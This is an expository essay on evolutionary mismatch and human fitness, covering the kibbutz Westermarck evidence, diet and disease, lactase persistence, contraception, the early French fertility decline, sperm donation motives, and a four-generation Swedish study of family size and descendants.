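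Ecologists call this an evolutionary trap, because a cue that used to lead animals to a good choice now leads them to a bad one. Writers also cite the bottle as a supernormal stimulus, an object that exaggerates a natural cue and provokes a stronger response than the real thing. That is plausible, since a bottle is much bigger than a female, but a male's refusal to leave a bottle shows only that the bottle attracts him. Showing that it attracts him more than a female does would require giving males a choice between the two.

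### Children who grew up together

People, presumably unlike beetles, can know that they have made a mistake, which is why evolutionary psychologists are interested in the kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel. Until the early 1980s, most kibbutzim raised children of the same age together in one house, where they ate, studied, bathed and slept.

Many animals usually avoid breeding with close relatives because inbreeding lowers the fitness of the offspring (Leedale, Vullioud and colleagues, 2024, *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats, Fukomys damarensis*). In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people develop a sexual aversion to anyone they lived closely with from early childhood. Tooby and Cosmides explain that such a mechanism could have evolved because inbreeding was harmful, foragers often lived near relatives they could have mated with,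 and children who spent their first years together were usually kin. In a kibbutz nursery, which Tooby and Cosmides call an environmental "mutation", the same mechanism would respond to unrelated children as if they were siblings.

As with Susan's salted eggs, a researcher who expected the avoidance to be adaptive now would have to look for a hidden benefit. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that the benefit could be that strangers may be easier to deceive than people who have known you since infancy.

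Whether the mechanism pays depends on how often childhood companions are kin. *Beyond Westermarck* describes the trade-off as one between the benefit of avoiding siblings and the cost of losing possible mates who only seem to be siblings. Let p be the chance that a co-reared child is kin, b the benefit of avoiding a relative and c the cost of avoiding someone unrelated. Avoidance pays when

p × b > (1 − p) × c

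The numbers below are purely illustrative. They assume that b = 4 and c = 1, in arbitrary units of fitness.

| Chance that a companion is kin (p) | Expected benefit (p × b) | Expected cost ((1 − p) × c) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.1 | +3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | −0.95 |

The sign changes where p equals c/(b + c), which is 0.2 here. In a nursery of children the same age, p is close to zero, since hardly any of them except twins could be siblings. Selection favoured the mechanism Westermarck proposed while p was high, but the mechanism doesn't estimate p, so a woman's knowledge that her classmate is unrelated to her has no effect on it.

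The loss may still be tiny, because a kibbutz member who ruled out a few classmates could marry someone from another age group, another kibbutz or the army. If c is 0.1 instead of 1, the net effect at p = 0.01 is about −0.06.

### Re-examining the kibbutz evidence

Joseph Shepher made the case famous by examining the marriages of 2,769 couples from 211 kibbutzim. Only 14 of the couples came from the same peer group. Of those, according to *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, eight had joined the same group only after the age of six, and twelve only after the age of three. Shepher's 1971 abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, gives the number of marriages within a peer group as zero, presumably because he did not count couples who joined the same group late. Shepher also studied all 65 second-generation adolescents and adults in one kibbutz and found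 no sexual activity between natives of the same peer group.

Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, explains why this evidence is weaker than it looks. John Hartung re-analysed the marriages and found about as many within peer groups as chance would predict, given how many other partners were available. Marriage is also a poor measure of desire, since people don't marry most of the people they find attractive.

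For *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, Shor and Simchai (2009) interviewed 60 adults who had grown up in the communal system. More than half recalled a strong or moderate attraction to at least one peer, and almost none described any aversion. Only three, however, had had a romantic or sexual relationship with a peer. Many feared that an affair would damage the group, and people from close-knit groups reported less attraction. Critics replied that interviewees may have exaggerated to please the interviewer, and that without a comparison group the study could not show whether they were less attracted to peers than to other people.

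Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim in 2012 and drew the opposite conclusion. On a scale from −10 (strong aversion) to 10 (strong attraction), the men in their two samples averaged −2.05 and −1.39 towards female peers. Men who had lived with a peer for longer felt less attracted to her. Women who had lived with a peer for longer felt more attracted to him, which Westermarck's hypothesis does not predict.

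Shor thinks the two sets of results are compatible, and that seems right. A man who longed for one girl in his group and had no interest in the other eight would count as attracted in the interviews but could still have a negative average in the survey. The survey also measured current feelings, often years after the group had split up.

Lieberman and Lobel's participants also judged sex between siblings far more wrong than sex between classmates (3.76 versus 8.86, on a scale where 1 is most wrong), even though kibbutz children spent more time with classmates than with siblings. Shor, who co-wrote the interview study, takes this as evidence that the incest taboo is powerful. Another possibility is that people also recognize siblings by seeing their mother care for a newborn, though kibbutz infants slept in a separate children's house.

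Shepher believed that kibbutz parents welcomed marriages between peers, but Shor quotes several earlier observers who thought that both adults and children discouraged romance within the group. If those observers were right, low interest in classmates could partly reflect social pressure.

In Taiwan and Lebanon, by contrast, social pressure favored marriage between people who had grown up together. Arthur Wolf studied over 14,000 Taiwanese marriages. Some were "minor" marriages, in which a family adopted a girl and raised her to marry their son. Couples who first met on their wedding day had 25% more children than couples in minor marriages and were far less likely to divorce. The earlier the family had adopted the girl, the fewer children the couple tended to have. In a Lebanese village, Justine McCabe found that marriages between the children of two brothers, who often grew up together,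 produced 23% fewer children. Adopted brides may have had other reasons to be unhappy, including harsh treatment and the low status of minor marriages, but Shor accepts that growing up together may well reduce attraction.

The evidence favours a modest reduction in attraction over the near-automatic aversion that Westermarck described. Taiwan is the better example of a mismatch that leaves people with fewer descendants. The family there had already chosen the spouse, so c was large, and the couples had fewer children. Nobody has shown that avoiding classmates in the kibbutz left anyone with fewer children.

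### Sugar, salt and fat

The taste for sweet food is probably the most familiar example of mismatch. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a 2026 review, expresses it as the rule "if there is sweet-tasting food, eat it immediately". The rule was useful when food was scarce and sweetness indicated ripe fruit, which would soon be gone. Fat is dense in energy, which the human body, with its large brain and long life, needs a lot of. The body also needs salt, which is scarce in many plant foods. Manufacturers can now supply sweet, fatty and salty food cheaply and in any quantity. Candy can be sweeter than any fruit, so it is plausibly a supernormal stimulus.

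This is plausible, but a more specific version has held up poorly. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that frequent famines had favoured "thrifty" gene variants that made people store fat efficiently, and that these variants cause diabetes where food is plentiful. *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses* (Brassington et al., 2024) reports that cross-cultural data on hunter-gatherers do not support the premise of frequent famine. Foragers cope with shortages by moving, switching foods and sharing. Brassington and colleagues think a broader version may be right, in which humans in general evolved to seek and store energy because their bodies need a lot of it.

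Diet may not be the best predictor of who becomes ill when a way of life changes. In *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*, Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026) compared ten measures of lifestyle with 16 measures of health, such as blood pressure and body fat. They studied about 3,700 Turkana, traditionally herders in Kenya, and 1,119 Orang Asli, Indigenous people of Peninsular Malaysia. Some still lived largely off the land, while others lived in cities. Infrastructure and material wealth predicted health better than diet did, including how much sugar, salt and cooking oil people consumed.

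This result doesn't rule out sugar as a cause, but it makes it hard to attribute the whole change in health to an evolved taste for sweetness. Watowich and colleagues suspect that electricity and solid houses are proxies for factors they did not measure, including physical activity and how long a community has had access to markets.

### Costs that are not mismatch

Some odd or harmful traits are by-products of adaptations rather than cases of mismatch, and never had a function of their own. Reading, for instance, uses eyes and a capacity for language that evolved long before writing. Its novelty alone doesn't make it a mismatch, because reading rarely harms anyone.

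Other fitness losses are as old as the mechanism that causes them. A small bird that feeds a cuckoo chick loses a breeding season, but this is not a mismatch if cuckoos have exploited its species for thousands of generations. In the table above, avoidance has a large net benefit when p is 0.9, even though the mechanism misclassifies the one companion in ten who is unrelated. Selection favours designs that do well on average, so a single failure is not evidence that the environment has changed.

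Harm to health or happiness is also different from a loss of fitness. *The Evolutionary Misfit*, a December 2025 review, describes selection as producing bodies that are good enough for reproduction but poorly suited to long-term health. A man who has a heart attack at 70, after raising four children and helping with his grandchildren, may have lost very little fitness. A mismatch can also reduce fitness without making anyone unhappy.

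That distinction matters for Longman and Shaw's argument that industrialisation threatens human fitness. They cite evidence that pollution, noise and chronic stress impair reproductive, immune, cognitive and physical function. They acknowledge that good studies are scarce, and propose experiments that expose people to natural and industrial surroundings for days instead of minutes. Even if such studies found harm, someone with slightly impaired fertility may have as many children as they would have had otherwise.

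### Can a mismatch story fail?

Researchers can't observe the past directly, so they risk circular reasoning. Someone who infers from people's sweet tooth that sugar was scarce can't then use that scarcity to explain the sweet tooth. Tooby and Cosmides reply that the present is full of traces of the past besides fossils. Light and chemistry haven't changed, so researchers can still study part of the ancestral environment. The diets of living foragers and the DNA in old bones provide further evidence.

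Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, propose three requirements for calling a disease a mismatch:

- It should be more common or more severe in the new environment than in conditions closer to the ancestral ones.
- Some identifiable difference between the environments should account for it.
- Researchers should be able to show how the change produces the disease, ideally by finding a gene variant that selection used to favour or maintain and that now does harm.

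Heart disease meets the first two criteria. It is rare in groups that live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming, whose members get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial societies. These groups are only a proxy for ancestral populations, since no living population is ancestral. There is much less genetic evidence for mismatch. One of the few clear cases is *APOL1*, a gene with variants that are common in Africa because they protect against the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. In the United States, where the parasites are absent, the same variants raise the risk of kidney disease in African Americans.

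The gene variant *APOE* ε4 is a much-discussed candidate for evolutionary mismatch. It greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in industrial societies but remains common. Earlier work in Bolivia, Ghana and Ecuador had linked it to higher fertility, which suggested that it might have been beneficial in ancestral conditions. In *Divergent biological consequences of APOE isoforms across industrialized and non-industrial environments* (September 2026), Watowich, Petersen and colleagues looked for such benefits in 1,966 Turkana and Orang Asli. The variant raised cholesterol regardless of lifestyle. Its effects on the immune system varied with lifestyle among the Orang Asli but not among the Turkana. Carriers had a slightly longer reproductive lifespan, though not consistently in both groups, and they did not have more children.

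Mismatch may still be part of the explanation, but the variant could also have persisted because it does most of its damage late in life, when selection is weak, or because a benefit in youth outweighs that damage. Mismatch explanations can therefore be hard to support when they predict who should be better off, and where.

### Milk and the last ten thousand years

Lactase persistence shows that human evolution continued after farming began, though mismatch stories often assume it had more or less stopped by then. Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, once they are weaned. About 35% of people now keep producing it as adults, according to *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic landscape and its global significance* (2026). The main European variant became common only in the last few thousand years. People who carry it can digest fresh milk as adults, so milk is no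 longer a mismatch for them.

The variant's present frequencies reflect migration as well as where milk-drinking was useful. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2025) reports that across South Asian populations the variant tracks ancestry from Eurasian steppe herders almost perfectly, so migration accounts for most of the differences between groups.

Tooby and Cosmides treated lactase persistence as a minor exception, but there now seem to be many more. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people and identified 479 places in the genome where selection very probably acted in the last 10,000 years. Genetic predictors of body fat declined, which counts against the idea that farming made famine common enough to favour fat storage. Akbari and colleagues caution that these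 predictors come from industrial societies and may have predicted something different in the past.

Variants that affect blood, immunity and inflammation were overrepresented among the selected variants, with no clear excess of variants linked to psychiatric or behavioural traits. The findings therefore give little reason to think that selection has substantially changed hunger or lust since the Pleistocene.

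Selection is also slow compared with industrial change. Akbari and colleagues estimate a median advantage of 0.86%. By the simple formula for an asexual population, a variant with that advantage needs about 257 generations, or roughly 7,000 years, to go from 10% of the population to 50%. In the nine generations or so since the Industrial Revolution began, it would have gone from 10% to about 10.7%.

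### What learning can fix

People can adjust to new surroundings without genetic change. *Precision nutrition across climates* (2025) points out that many Central Asian herders eat large amounts of dairy food without lactase persistence. Fermenting milk removes some of its lactose. People also settled deserts and the Arctic far faster than selection could have produced a separate design for each. A species whose members can learn and copy their neighbours should suffer less from mismatch than a beetle.

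Learning works best when the bad result arrives quickly. Someone who gets cramps from fresh milk can learn to avoid it within a day or two. Eating too much cake, however, gives pleasure at once and may lead to diabetes thirty years later, so in the meantime the person learns to seek out cake.

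## Contraception, sperm donation and reproduction people pass up

Contraception is the standard example of human goals diverging from genetic fitness because the behaviour can't be explained as a mistake about its results. A couple who use a condom know that it prevents pregnancy, and that is usually why they use it. A male jewel beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle, by contrast, has presumably mistaken it for a female.

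For almost all of human history, fertile people who had sex regularly eventually had children. A strong desire for sex, plus affection for babies once they were born, was enough to keep people reproducing. Contraception lets people have sex without pregnancy, and they still want sex when they use it. Contraception is "not a turnoff", as the psychologist Steven Pinker writes in his obituary of Symons, *Sage of Sex and Psyche* (Quillette, 2025).

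In *Against Nature*, a 1997 magazine article, Pinker argues that birds that mate outside their pair want sex, as human adulterers do, and aren't trying to make babies. He is responding to the linguist Derek Bickerton, who had written that such birds usually aim to make babies, whereas human adulterers usually try to avoid them. Pinker's reason is that birds don't know sex leads to babies, while the adulterers know how to prevent pregnancy.

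### Sexual desire and the number of children

Couples who use contraception, like the man who still wants sex after a vasectomy, show that sexual desire is not a desire for offspring. This supports divergence in sense (a), where fitness is not the goal the mind represents, but only for sexual desire. The same people may also want children, and many couples stop using contraception to have one.

It is harder to show that contraception lowers fitness (sense (b)), because fewer births can mean more surviving children. Suppose a woman in a poor farming village has 24 fertile years (the survival rates here are invented). If she gives birth every two years, she has 12 children, and if 40% reach adulthood, she raises 4.8 on average. With three years between births she has 8 children, but each gets more milk and attention, and if 65% survive she raises 5.2. With four years between births she has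 6, and even if 75% survive she raises 4.5. Contraception would therefore increase her fitness if it lengthened the gap between births from two years to three, but reduce it if it lengthened the gap from three years to four.

Couples who use contraception to have no children at all are a clearer case, unless they make up the loss by helping relatives. Pinker, for example, says in a video from the publisher Macmillan that he has no children and that most people he knows have fewer than they could. He understands the genetic consequences and seems content with them. If childlessness has lowered his fitness, as it probably has, he diverges from it in sense (c). Keith Stanovich goes further and treats contraception as a rebellion against the genes.

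About 870 million of the world's 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 used a modern method of contraception in 2021, according to the United Nations. Even so, researchers at the Guttmacher Institute and the World Health Organization estimated that 121 million pregnancies a year between 2015 and 2019, nearly half of the total, were unintended. More than half of those ended in abortion. Sex still often leads to pregnancy when people lack a reliable method or don't use one consistently, so contraception clearly affects how closely births match people's wishes, but it explains much less about why people came to want small families.

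### France before modern contraceptives

According to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016), evolutionary psychologists commonly hold that people evolved to strive for sex and status rather than for any particular family size, and that efficient contraceptives have now cut the link between sex and reproduction. Colleran adds that hardly anyone has developed this view into a theory of why fertility fell. Such a theory would have to account for France, where fertility fell long before efficient contraceptives existed.

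France had no modern census until the nineteenth century, so Blanc (2023), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, used family trees posted on geni.com. Amateur genealogists tend to record their direct ancestors but not those ancestors' siblings, which makes families look much smaller than they were. Blanc therefore kept only people whose trees recorded siblings somewhere in the previous four generations, which left 31,553 individuals, about a tenth of the French sample. Their fertility closely matches the census figures for the years when both exist.

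The decline in French fertility began around 1760. In less than forty years, the average number of children per woman fell from more than 4.5 to 3.5, according to Blanc's *France's baby bust* (Works in Progress, 2023). English women at the time were having almost six. An earlier analysis, based on registers from mostly rural places, had put the start at 1776. Both dates are before the French Revolution and almost two centuries before the contraceptive pill.

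Condoms made of linen or animal intestine existed, but they were expensive and uncommon. Most couples who limited their families probably used withdrawal, which people had known about since biblical times. In 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that "fatal secrets unknown to any animal but man" had reached the villages. French peasants seem to have limited births well enough to reduce the average family by one child, although Pinker writes that children were difficult to postpone before effective contraception. The peasants' great-grandparents could have used the same method, so the change that needs explaining is in couples' willingness to use it.

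Blanc attributes the decline in French fertility to the Catholic Church, which condemned withdrawal as a sin, losing its hold on people. In Provence, wills from the period refer less and less to God and the saints, and fewer of them request perpetual masses for the dead. To compare regions, Blanc uses the share of priests who refused in 1791 to swear allegiance to the revolutionary state, which was higher where the Church had stayed strong. People born in places with many such priests had more children than people born elsewhere after 1760, but not before. The timing of the decline differed as much between secular Provence and Catholic Brittany as between France and England. Wealth is not a promising explanation, because in 1750 the French literacy rate was half that of England and Wales, and about half of French children died before the age of five.

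A priest's refusal in 1791 is an indirect measure of what villagers believed thirty years earlier, and it could reflect local politics as well as piety. Blanc's best evidence against this is that, among people born in the same district, those whose parents had migrated from more religious districts had more children. That difference is hard to attribute to the local institutions they shared.

Inheritance law also mattered, though later. Reforms during the Revolution required parents to divide their property equally among all their children, including daughters. *Revolutionary Transition* (Gay, Gobbi and Goñi, 2026) estimates that these reforms reduced completed fertility by half a child, and gives parents' wish to avoid splitting up the family's land as a key reason. Fertility was already falling before the reforms, but they probably helped to keep the decline going.

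The long-run effect on population looks enormous. In the mid-eighteenth century France had about 25 million inhabitants and England 5.5 million. Today they have about 68 million and 56 million. If France's population had grown at England's rate, it would now be roughly 255 million (25 × 56 / 5.5).

A whole country having fewer children doesn't show which heritable designs within it did worse than their rivals, so those missing millions aren't necessarily lost fitness. Blanc also counts births, and when so many children died young, some couples with three or four may have raised as many adults as their neighbours with six. An undivided farm may also have helped the heirs to marry. The French decline is good evidence that people could separate sex from reproduction without modern devices, which again supports sense (a). It is only weak evidence for sense (b) and almost no evidence about sense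 (c), because peasants in 1770 had no concept of genetic fitness.

### The sperm-bank argument

Sperm banks pay donors, even though a donor can have children whom other people carry, feed and educate. If men wanted to maximize their fitness, they would compete fiercely to donate and would pay to do it.

It isn't clear who made this argument first. Symons doesn't mention sperm banks in the 1990 article, but he makes much the same point about couples of ordinary means as Tooby and Cosmides make about the Hutterites. Everyone can see that some of these couples have very large families, yet few people copy them. Pinker came close to the sperm-bank argument in 1997, when he wrote that no one really strives to spread their genes except for a fertility doctor who had inseminated patients with his own semen, the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners, and "other weirdos". In the obituary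 in Quillette, he observes that sperm banks are not plagued by "reverse embezzlement", meaning men who sneak in their own deposits. He says this while setting out Symons's views, so the idea may have been Symons's even if the phrase is Pinker's.

Sperm donation offers a large potential gain in reproductive fitness. *Ethical sperm donation*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, quotes press reports that the average donor at Cryos, a big Danish sperm bank, will have about 25 children, and some will have more than 100. Each of those children carries as many of the donor's genes as a biological child he raises himself.

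Sperm banks reject the great majority of applicants, so the average man can't count on 25 children. If a bank accepts one applicant in twenty and each accepted donor has 25 children, the expected return on applying is 25 / 20 = 1.25 children. Applying takes some forms and a few samples, followed by regular visits if he is accepted. Even if the bank accepts only one in a hundred, the expected return is a quarter of a child, for far less effort than eighteen years of parenting. If every man applied, the average return would collapse, because the number of women who want donor sperm would stay about the same. But men who maximized fitness would keep applying until the return fell, and men don't apply in such numbers.

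One possible reply from defenders of the maximizer view is that sperm banks are too new for selection to have produced a desire to use them. This is true, and it is what we would expect if people are adaptation-executors. But it doesn't support the claim that people work out what is best for their fitness in present conditions, because men know that donating sperm can give them biological children.

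A second reply is that the law limits how many children a donor can have. British clinics, for example, may use one man's sperm to create at most ten families. But ten families would still give him far more children than most men have, and limits on clinics do little to stop private donation. So although legal limits can explain why donors rarely have 500 children, they don't explain why so few men try to reach even the ten-family limit.

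A better reply is that most men never think of donating, so their inaction is weak evidence of what they would choose if they knew the facts. Still, people with strong desires tend to look for ways to satisfy them. Hungry people look for food without being reminded, and infertile couples quickly learn a lot about fertility treatment.

*Motivational stimuli to donate sperm among non-donor students* reports how male students rated possible reasons for donating on a scale from 1 to 5. Money had the highest average rating (3.8), followed by altruism (3.4) and a free medical evaluation (2.8). Passing on genes came last (2.3). The strongest deterrents were losing their anonymity (4.0), regretting it later (3.8) and harming a future relationship or family (3.7). A fitness-maximizer might also worry about harming a relationship, since he could have fewer children if his partner left, but he would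 have to expect to lose a great many to outweigh the 25 he could have by donating.

Comparing donation with contraception helps explain men's lack of interest in donating. Contraception lets couples have the experiences that used to lead to children, without having children. A donor gets genetic children but no lover, pregnancy or baby to hold, and the only sign of his success may be a number in a clinic's records. If people's motives respond to the experiences, people should like contraception and feel little about donation. The sperm-bank argument is stronger evidence for sense (a) than contraception is, because it counts against any powerful desire for genetic offspring, while contraception counts only against the idea that sexual desire is a desire for offspring. The argument supports (b) for men whom a bank would accept, and (c) only for those who have considered donating, understood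 what it would do for their genes, and are happy to have said no.

### Donors who want to pass on their genes

Pinker's claim that only a few weirdos strive to spread their genes is too strong. In *Online sperm donation*, a 2016 survey of men who offered sperm through a website, the typical respondent rated the importance of "to pass on my genes" at 4 out of 5 and of helping others at 5. About half said that payment was not important at all. *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* reports interviews with 19 men whom a Danish sperm bank had turned down. Most mentioned wanting to help people have children, but passing on their genes was also a theme.

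Men who donate through sperm banks seem to care more about money than men who donate online. *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men donating* reports that payment had a median importance of 3 for sperm-bank donors and 1 for online donors, and that online donors cared more about having children. In *Experiences and attitudes of Danish men who were sperm donors*, several men recalled donation as an easier and more amusing way to earn money than other student jobs, though all of them also mentioned helping infertile people.

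These men chose to donate or tried to, so their cases show that some people want to pass on their genes, but not how common that wish is. Passing on one's genes is also a much weaker goal than maximizing them, and one or two children might satisfy it completely.

A few men have gone much further. One American donor learned that he had 70 children, whom he tracked on a spreadsheet. By 2013 the total had apparently passed 200. Jonathan Jacob Meijer, a Dutchman, allegedly fathered about 550 children through sperm banks and private donations, according to *Is Participating in the Fertility Industry Ethical?*, an article from a Christian advocacy group. The Dutch Donor Child Foundation sued him, and he faces a fine of about $110,000 if he donates again.

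Since 2016, consumer DNA tests have exposed several fertility doctors who secretly inseminated patients with their own sperm between the 1970s and the 1990s. One of them, Donald Cline of Indianapolis, pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for lying about it.

The behaviour of these men probably raised their fitness, so they are exceptions to divergence in sense (b). Whether they are exceptions to (a) depends on what they wanted, which can't be inferred from how many children they had. A doctor might use his own sperm because no other donor was available. The Californian sperm bank for Nobel laureates, which also accepted men without the prize, had one publicly known donor, the physicist William Shockley. He was a eugenicist, and may have wanted the next generation to be cleverer without much caring whose children they were. A man with hundreds of offspring might enjoy being needed, or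 like seeing the number grow. If he wanted fitness itself, he would also care whether those children had children, and he would want his sister to have a large family.

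## Whether low fertility in rich societies reduces genetic fitness

Women in most rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, and sperm donors with hundreds of children are rare exceptions. South Korea is the best-known case of low fertility. Its total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if she lived through the current year's birth rates at every age, fell from 0.78 in 2022 to 0.72 in 2023, the lowest in the world (Kim, Bloomberg, 2024). It has since recovered a little, to 0.80 in 2025 (*Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, The Korea Times, 2026) and 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026 (*Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September*, The Korea Times, 2026).

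A generation replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman where mortality is low. If Korea's fertility rate stayed at 0.80, 100 women would have about 39 daughters, and those daughters would have about 15 daughters between them.

The TFR can exaggerate a decline when women postpone having children, because the delayed births are counted only in later years. Some South Korean women seem to be postponing births. Between 2020 and 2025, annual births per 1,000 women fell from 30.6 to 21.2 at ages 25 to 29, but rose from 42.3 to 52.1 at ages 35 to 39. Still, postponement is unlikely to explain the whole gap between South Korea's TFR of 0.80 and the replacement level of 2.1.

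Low fertility has also spread well beyond rich countries. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the global fertility rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that humanity is probably already below replacement for the first time. Most of the fall has been in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, explains that they put the global replacement level nearer 2.20 because more children die young in poor countries. The UN's central projection is that the world will fall below that level in about two decades, but 37 countries recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

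### Comparing people within a country

Like the decline in France, these figures don't show that anyone's fitness has fallen. If everybody in a country has half as many children as before, the average number of children halves both for carriers of a genetic variant and for the whole population, so the variant's share of the next generation stays the same.

Comparing fertility across countries doesn't help much either. If Koreans keep having fewer children than other people, gene variants that are common in Korea, such as the one that causes dry earwax, will become rarer worldwide. But dry earwax isn't why Koreans have fewer children, so this wouldn't be selection against that variant.

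To see whether low fertility reduces fitness, it is useful to compare people who live in similar conditions but have different numbers of children. Suppose one heritable disposition leads people to have two children and another leads them to have four. The two-child disposition has lower fitness if children from small and large families have about the same number of descendants each. It could have higher fitness if children from small families have far more descendants each, just as a bird can raise more young from a smaller brood. Researchers would need to follow families for several generations to find out.

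### Vining's problem

Among the Yomut and the Kipsigis, richer men had more surviving children. In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), the demographer Daniel Vining reviewed evidence of the opposite pattern in modern societies, where people with more wealth, more success and higher measured aptitudes were reproducing less. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, because he took the field's basic postulate to be that individuals use favourable surroundings to increase their genetic representation in the next generation.

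Low fertility in rich societies was mainly a problem for researchers who expected present behaviour to be adaptive. If people act on motives that increased fitness in the past, they may not have many children today even when they can afford to.

One reply is that Vining counted descendants too soon. Each additional child reduces what parents can give the others, which biologists call the quantity-quality trade-off. Parents who stop at two can pay for more schooling and leave each child a larger inheritance. If those children do well and pass the advantage on, the small family may eventually have more descendants than the large one.

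Suppose one couple has two children, and every descendant in the next two generations has three. Another couple has four children, and every descendant in the next two generations has two. The second couple has more grandchildren (4 × 2 = 8, compared with 2 × 3 = 6), but the first has more great-grandchildren (18, compared with 16). A researcher who stopped counting at the grandchildren would conclude that having two children reduced the first couple's fitness.

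In several mathematical models, having fewer children can lead to more descendants in later generations, but only if small families produce better-off children and those children have more children of their own. For a long time, hardly any researchers had the data to test both conditions.

### Four generations in Uppsala

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, used Swedish registers to study whether low fertility reduces genetic fitness. They started with the 14,192 live births at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and kept 13,672 people after excluding those they couldn't trace and those who had emigrated permanently before age 60. They linked these people to all their registered biological descendants up to the end of 2009. By then nearly all the grandchildren had been born, but many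 great-grandchildren had not.

The members of this cohort had 1.7 children each on average, or 2.3 if they had any. Their own parents had averaged 3.2.

Children from small families did end up better off. People from families with one or two children had better school marks than people from families with seven or more, by about a third of a standard deviation, and higher incomes, by about a fifth. They were also much more likely to go to university. Having parents of high social position made a bigger difference than having few siblings, and having few siblings helped most when the parents had high social position.

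The advantage lasted for generations, though it faded. The number of children the original parents had explained 2.0% of the variation in education among their children, 1.1% among their grandchildren and 0.3% among their great-grandchildren.

To find out whether any of this led to more descendants, Goodman and colleagues needed a measure that combined children, grandchildren and later generations, some of them still young. They estimated how many more children each living descendant would have at Sweden's 2009 birth and death rates, given the descendant's age, sex and number of children so far. They multiplied each estimate by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member (1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild, 1/8 for a great-grandchild and 1/16 for the generation after that) and added up the results.

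Suppose a woman born in 1920 has one daughter, now 62, who will have no more children. She also has a grandson who can expect 1.2 more children, a granddaughter who can expect 0.4, and a two-year-old great-granddaughter who can expect 1.8. The expectations are invented, but the calculation is the one in the study:

(1/2 × 0) + (1/4 × 1.2) + (1/4 × 0.4) + (1/8 × 1.8) = 0.625

The daughter herself adds nothing to the total because her childbearing is over, but her children and grandchild add to it. A second daughter with an identical family would double the woman's total to 1.25. Having one daughter would be the better choice only if having a second left both so much worse off that each one's line contributed less than half of what an only daughter's would.

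Estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, whether the cohort member's parents had been of high or low social position. The line would bend downwards if an intermediate number were best, but it didn't even flatten at the top. The optimum was therefore far above the average of 1.7 children.

Grandchildren and great-grandchildren of the original small families were no more likely than those of large families to survive to 16 or marry by 40, and they didn't have more children. Cohort members from families of seven or more had slightly higher estimated fitness than those from families of one or two, by 0.12 standard deviations.

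The correlation between a person's number of children and their estimated fitness was 0.84, so number of children accounted for 71% of the variation in fitness. The correlation for number of grandchildren was 0.97. Part of the 0.84 correlation is automatic, because anyone with no children has an estimated fitness of zero. The linear relationship between number of children and fitness among people who had children is better evidence against the adaptive reply.

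### Early and late families

Cohort members with high-status parents had about as many grandchildren as others with the same number of children, but fewer great-grandchildren by 2009, because people in these families started having children later. In the cohort itself, the average age at first birth was 27.2 for those with high-status parents and 25.8 for those with low-status parents. More of the high-status families' great-grandchildren were therefore still to be born after 2009.

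Having children earlier is usually an advantage in a growing population, but Goodman and colleagues point out that this can reverse in a shrinking one. If two lineages both average 1.8 children per couple, each generation is 90% as large as the one before. Over 150 years, a lineage with 25-year generations goes through six generations and shrinks to 53% of its original size, while one with 30-year generations goes through five and shrinks to 59%. Counting great-grandchildren on a particular date would still make the lineage with shorter generations look more successful.

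### How far the Swedish result reaches

Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data, so they couldn't tell whether any gene variants were becoming more or less common. Their cohort also came from a single part of Sweden, which has an unusually strong welfare state. They expect small families to bring larger social advantages in places without one. That might make the adaptive reply more plausible elsewhere, although a larger income advantage would still have to lead to more children.

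Another difficulty is that family sizes were not randomly assigned. If a fondness for children runs in families, people with four children may have had more grandchildren partly because they passed on that fondness, which would hide some of the disadvantage of each additional child. The measure also counts only direct descendants, so it misses any help a childless aunt gave her nieces and nephews. Her help would have to be very effective to make up the difference, since by Hamilton's rule it would need to produce two additional nieces or nephews for each child she gave up.

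Having fewer, richer children could also increase fitness if rich families survive rare disasters in which poor families die out. Sweden had no famine and fought no war in the period, so the Uppsala data can't be used to test this. But if four children normally leave twice as many descendants as two, the small family's descendants would have to be at least twice as likely to survive the disaster. I don't know of a reason to expect this in general.

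Earlier studies had found much the same thing over shorter periods. In 1995 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues reported on men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, whom they had recruited at service stations, according to Goodman and colleagues. In 2001 Ulrich Mueller used samples of American military personnel and German physicians. Having more children did not noticeably harm the children's own reproduction in either study. Both studies stopped at the children's generation, and none of the samples represented the general population. But the samples were unrepresentative in different ways, which makes it less likely that the results agreed because of how the participants were chosen.

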